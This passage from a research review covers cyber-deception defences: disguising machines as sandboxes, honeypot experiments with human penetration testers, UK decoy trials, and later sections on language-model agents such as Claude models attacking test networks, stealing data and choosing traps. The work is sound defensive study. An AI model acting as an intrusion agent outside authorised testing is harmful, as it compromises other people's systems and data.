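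More testing lets the disguise spread further, up to a point. If half of machines are defended, running two independent tests of a program in each sandbox instead of one raises the limit from one third to one half. Further tests don't raise it, because a malware author can always ignore the sandboxes and attack everywhere, which harms half of all machines. If all machines are defended, attacking everywhere gains the author nothing, and ten tests raise the limit from one half to about 91%.

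These shares refer to all the machines that the malware's author hopes to reach. If an office disguises its hundred computers as sandboxes, it hardly changes the calculation for an author whose malware spreads worldwide. The disguise could therefore protect the office for years if few others used it, which a hundred dummy machines could not do. An author targeting only that office would notice at once that every computer there looks like a sandbox.

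Something like this may already have happened by accident with virtual machines. Chen and colleagues predicted in 2008 that detecting a virtual machine would become less useful to malware as more companies used them for ordinary work, and by 2020 fewer malware samples were checking for them.

Malware authors can also look for flaws in the disguise, such as a planted file with the right name but the wrong contents. Zarras (2014), in *The Art of False Alarms in the Game of Deception*, suggests supplying the real files to fix this. Chen and colleagues argue that even a badly imitated sign suggests that somebody is guarding the machine, and that deeper checks take the attacker more work. The first argument holds only while fakes are rare. If thousands of ordinary users installed the same imperfect disguise, attackers could use its flaws to identify ordinary users.

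### Disguising both kinds of machine

In a network that contains real honeypots, the defender can disguise honeypots as ordinary machines and ordinary machines as honeypots, as in Carroll and Grosu's game. Miah and colleagues (2020) also modelled this two-sided deception as a game but evaluated it only by calculation. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) then tested it on people.

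The researchers recruited 48 participants who had passed a short test of security knowledge, and gave each an hour to steal files from a simulated network of 40 machines. Twenty of the machines were honeypots, but participants were not told how many. Stealing a file from a real machine earned 100 points, and stealing one from a honeypot lost 100. A participant who broke in and left without the file gained or lost 30 points instead. Because gains and losses were equal and half the machines were honeypots, an attacker who chose machines at random would break even on average.

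In the default condition, real machines and honeypots kept their usual features, so careful participants could tell them apart. In the second condition, the honeypots looked like real machines. In the third, the real machines were also made to look like honeypots. Participants directed a larger share of their attacks at honeypots in both disguised conditions than in the default one, but the two disguised conditions did not differ significantly.

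Other measures differed less between conditions. The share of successful attacks that hit honeypots was about the same in all three, as were the scores. Thefts from honeypots increased with disguise, but the differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper reports them as significant. Participants attacked a median of 12 or 13 machines in every condition, so the disguises did not deter them.

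Part of the main result may come from how the simulation worked, because the disguises also changed the chance that a break-in attempt would succeed, and participants could retry after failing. The table shows what would happen if participants chose machines blindly and kept trying each one until they got in (calculated here).

| Condition | Success per try on a honeypot | Success per try on a real machine | Share of tries aimed at honeypots |
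|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100% | 40% | 29% |
| Honeypots disguised | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Both disguised | 40% | 80% | 67% |

If the researchers counted every try as an attack, honeypots would have received more attacks in the disguised conditions even if the disguises fooled nobody. That would also explain why the number of successful attacks did not change. The 80% is also a concern, because a real machine that imitates a honeypot's weaknesses too faithfully becomes easier to break into.

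The third condition may also have tested too simple a form of two-sided deception. If the researchers disguised every machine, participants who saw their scores after each theft could have learned that each label meant the opposite, which is why defenders in signalling games don't falsify every label. The experiment had 13 to 21 participants in each condition, none of them professional attackers, so it could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two forms of disguise.

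### Software that won't run and malware that never checks

Disguising a real machine as a virtual one can also stop legitimate software, because some of it refuses to run on virtual machines, for instance to prevent copying or cheating. Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unmasking the Veiled* that 14% of malicious apps and 4% of harmless ones would not run in an analysis environment that failed to hide itself. At those rates, someone who installed a hundred harmless apps for every malicious one would lose about four harmless apps for a one-in-seven chance of stopping the malicious one, and most people would remove the disguise.

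In its developers' tests, SCARECROW had little or no effect on the most commonly used software, and it can limit the damage by showing the false signs only to untrusted programs. A company that approves its staff's software in advance could do this more easily than a person at home. Herzog and colleagues had not yet measured how their version affects legitimate software.

Zarras's system, also called SCARECROW but unrelated to the later one, disguises a web browser as the automated kind that researchers use to find malicious pages. The mouse stopped working in some online games because the browser hid mouse movements to look as though nobody was using it. Users can switch off a feature for a site, but they must first decide that the site is safe.

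The same experiment shows that much malware never checks whether it is on a decoy. Zarras's browser blocked attacks from 437 of 8,291 malicious pages, about 5%. He searched the code of the other pages and found no sign that they were trying to hide from researchers. He suspects that most of their operators use bought tools that lack this feature.

Some malware uses checks that a disguise can't easily fool. *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features* (2022) describes malware that waits for a mouse click or delays for longer than a sandbox usually watches. On a real computer, the user eventually clicks and the delay ends, even if the defender has planted fake tools.

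More recent work gives malware false information about more than whether it is in a sandbox. *ORCAGen* (2026) uses generative AI to match the deception to what a malicious program is doing. If the program searches for files to encrypt, for example, the system can return the names of decoy files. This could also work on malware that never checks for a sandbox. But legitimate programs such as backup software also search for files, so the defender must first decide which programs to deceive.

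## What do decoys do to attackers in experiments and trials?

In experiments, decoys make skilled attackers waste effort and reveal themselves, but they seldom stop an attack on their own. Warning attackers about possible decoys has not made decoys less useful, and in some tests warned attackers did worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people or AI systems attacking test networks, and none of it comes from malware authors.

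### The Tularosa study

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Tularosa study, in which 139 professional penetration testers each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network. Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses. The researchers analysed 123 of the participants, leaving out two sessions that went wrong and one unqualified participant.

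The network had 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux. About half of the participants also faced 50 virtual decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as the real machines did and recorded every contact. Attempts to break into a decoy always failed. The researchers told some participants, both with and without decoys, "There may be deception on the network." All participants played a spying group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible.

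| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Average successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Participants who took valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Valuable files taken | 180 | 63 | 60 | 31 |

The researchers left several real machines and decoys open to EternalBlue, a well-known way of breaking in through Windows file sharing. They counted the alerts afterwards by replaying the recorded traffic through intrusion-detection software, which would have missed the stealthiest attempts.

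The decoys drew effort away from the real machines. Participants who faced decoys typed an average of 22.8 commands that named a real machine, 29% fewer than the 32.0 typed by those who did not. The paper reports a probability below 1% of such a difference arising by chance, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 3% (calculated here).

Participants averaged 22.8 commands at real machines, but would have aimed only about 16 at them had they spread the same effort evenly over all 100 machines, so the decoys diverted less effort than they might have. Decoys probably drew about 34% of the commands that named a machine, close to their 35% share of network packets. The paper puts the share at 52%, but the 710 commands aimed at decoys are 52% of only the roughly 1,367 that the 60 participants aimed at real machines. Attacks on decoys never succeeded, whereas success on a real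 machine gave a participant reason to continue there.

The decoys did less to keep attackers out altogether. Thirteen of the 63 participants without decoys took valuable files, compared with 6 of the 60 with them. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant. In screen recordings, 21 of 62 participants without decoys and 17 of 58 with them used EternalBlue successfully at least once (totals added up here from the four groups).

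The decoys were better at detecting attackers. Every participant who faced them set off a decoy alert before reporting a break-in on a real machine, so a defender who reacted quickly enough could in principle have removed every intruder in time. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys, writing, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

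In the Moonraker study, which Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compare with their own experiment, the computers themselves returned false responses to some of the attackers' commands. Fewer participants finished their task with this deception than without it, and those who finished took longer.

### Warning the attackers

Warned participants touched a decoy sooner than unwarned ones, after 11.7 minutes on average compared with 20.6. They also set off more decoy alerts, about 19,700 each compared with 12,100. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception, and one participant complained of wasting a lot of time on the search.

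The warning may have made participants warier of individual machines. Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those without a warning. The researchers read this as slower progress, but it could equally mean that the decoys wasted less of the warned participants' time at that stage. The same wariness would explain why warned participants rarely tried EternalBlue on real machines. Their average of 0.87 alerts is only just significantly lower than that of the group with neither decoys nor a warning (p = .05). The study is therefore better evidence that a warning doesn't weaken decoys than that it strengthens them.

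Participants who were warned of deception but faced no decoys took fewer files than the control group, but no difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Some blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. A false rumour of honeypots might therefore confuse some intruders, but there is no good evidence that it would protect a company's machines.

The models assume that attackers know much more than these participants did, such as the share of honeypots or exactly how the sandboxes work. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes a pilot study that came closer to this. The same team of three experts attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart:

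- The first time, they knew nothing about decoys. Decoys made up 19% of the machines and received 83% of the team's exploits, probably because the team went for the machines that looked most vulnerable.
- The second time, they knew that there were decoys. They avoided the oldest Windows machines and attacked newer ones, but both kinds included decoys, so this did not help them.
- The third time, the researchers told them that there were decoys when there were none. They spent much of their time hunting for them and confidently labelled some real machines as fakes.
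- The fourth time, they had the decoy system's user guide. They could then avoid setting off alerts, but only by going back to slower, older methods.

In the last round, the decoys no longer caught the attackers but still slowed them down. The pilot had no comparison group, and by then the team had a good deal of practice. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues likewise expect decoys to become somewhat less effective if attackers learn which product a company uses, where the decoys are and how they are set up.

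### What the participants had at stake

Participants in the Tularosa study lost only time when they attacked a decoy, because there were no live defenders and no consequences for conspicuous activity. In terms of the break-even share, their loss on a honeypot was close to zero, so the theory predicts that they would keep attacking even when half the machines were decoys, as they did. The experiment therefore can't show whether honeypots deter people who fear being caught. Aggarwal and colleagues did take points away for stealing from a honeypot in their experiment on two-sided disguise, but losing points is a weak substitute for being arrested or losing a valuable break-in method.

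The time limit probably also affected the results. More than half of the participants said their usual jobs last a week or more, and someone with a week might work more cautiously and learn to recognise decoys. All of them worked for American companies and had permission to attack, so criminals might behave differently. However, the decoys were very simple, and more convincing ones might have wasted more of the participants' time.

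Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also compared the groups on many measures and, for lack of space, reported only the significant differences. Some of these may therefore be due to chance, though most point in the same direction. The decoys were added to the real network, so participants who faced them had twice as many machines to get through. Fifty more real machines might also have slowed participants down, although those machines would have given them something to steal.

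### The UK trials

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tried out decoys with organisations that might use them. Its post *Cyber deception trials* (December 2025) covers work with 121 organisations and 14 companies that sell decoys and related tools. The work included 10 product trials, in settings from cloud services to the computers that run industrial equipment.

The NCSC concluded that there is a strong case for using decoys more widely in the UK, alongside other defences. It found that they can help defenders see what is happening in many kinds of system, including old or unusual ones. But it warned that an organisation without a clear strategy may get noise rather than useful information. Badly configured decoys can miss attacks, give a false sense of security or even create openings for attackers, and decoys need ongoing maintenance. The low false-alarm rate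 that makes honeypots attractive therefore depends on proper setup.

The trials provide more information about running decoys than about how decoys affect attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports five NCSC findings. One was that outcomes are not always easy to measure. Another was that the industry uses its terms inconsistently, which makes it hard for customers to know what they are buying.

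Ninety per cent of the participants said they would not announce that they use decoys, although there is evidence that attackers do worse when they know about the decoys. The Tularosa results suggest that a company could admit to having decoys without losing much, as long as it kept their locations and workings secret. But this applies to human intruders, and a company that relies on dummy machines still has reason to keep quiet about them.

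### Automated attackers

A person with one day to attack a network has to choose which machines to try, so decoys use up some of that day, but a program may be fast enough to try every machine. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) ran scripted attackers on emulated networks, some of them modelled on real break-ins. Passive decoys delayed many of the scripts but rarely kept them from their goal. The defences that could stop them reacted to signs of an attacker, for example by restoring any computer that had touched a decoy to a clean state. Decoys also worked much less well on an attacker who knew the network. One arrangement delayed a script modelled on the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax by 49%, but delayed a script written with knowledge of the layout by only about 2.5%.

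Singer and colleagues also let a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose its own commands. It stole data in 2 of 10 attempts without decoys and in none of 30 with them, where it aimed about 90% of its commands at the decoys. If decoys made no difference, both successes would fall in the group without decoys about 6% of the time by chance (calculated here). Newer models are far more capable attackers, so this result may not hold for them.

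More capable models still choose traps. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises an experiment by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models 174 samples of material that an attacker might see, such as lists of files, and asked which lines were worth attacking. The models chose traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. Even when a model had identified a trap in its reasoning, it attacked the trap 73% of the time. Traps made the human testers less likely to choose real weaknesses but had no significant effect on the models, which often chose both. One would expect this when there is no penalty for choosing an extra line, but a real attacker who sets off an alarm may face consequences.

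A warning may matter more when the AI system has to carry out the attack. Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys, tested AI agents in a cloud environment, with roughly ten runs for each model and scenario. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, the decoys raised an alert before the attack succeeded. Telling a model about possible deception could also sharply reduce full compromise. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that this last finding conflicts with the Horizon3.ai result, in which models that recognised a trap usually attacked it anyway. The two tests differ in tasks, prompts and kinds of decoy, and nobody has yet established which difference matters.

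Decoys may add little protection once a defender has fixed the real weakness. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first found that a small model ignored every decoy and used a genuine password-like key that the system had leaked. He then ran 60 sessions with another small model. It stole the protected records in all 20 sessions where the leak remained, but in none of the 20 where he had closed the leak and none of the 20 where he had replaced the real key with a fake one. The fake key did help with detection, exposing the attacker in 19 of its 20 sessions. In a separate test, an AI agent doing legitimate work also used a fake key and lost its access. If companies let AI agents work on their networks, contact with a decoy will be a less reliable sign of an attack.

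A defender can also use decoys to decide which visitors to divert into something like a sandbox. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, by Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), a language model read a web application's code and planned fake pages and credentials for it. Once a visitor used one of these, or attacked a spot the model had marked as risky, the system sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. This cut successful attacks by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. ARTEX, an attack tool that criminals and spies had used within weeks of its release, went from 20 successes in 40 tasks to none, and from 15 in 20 new tasks to none. Its attacks still worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, so the defence diverted many attacks rather than preventing them. Roh and colleagues ran each task once per defence and did not test whether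 simply blocking the visitor would have worked as well. Their system also never had to pick out an attacker among many visitors, as it would on a real website.

### The missing test

No field test found so far has varied the share of decoys and measured how malware authors respond. The Tularosa study tested only one share, 50%, and its participants attacked by hand. The AI experiments compared networks with and without decoys, or different kinds of decoy, over hours or days. None of them measured whether adding undefended machines makes malware more likely to attack in a sandbox, the effect that dummy machines depend on.

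Such a test would be hard to run because only a large anti-malware company, or a group of them, could affect malware that spreads worldwide. They could add dummies in some countries and not in others, then compare how often new malware aimed at each country hides its behavior in a sandbox. They would also have to allow for other causes of changes in malware, such as companies' growing use of virtual machines. A single office would need far fewer dummies, but it would probably see too little custom-written malware to measure any effect.
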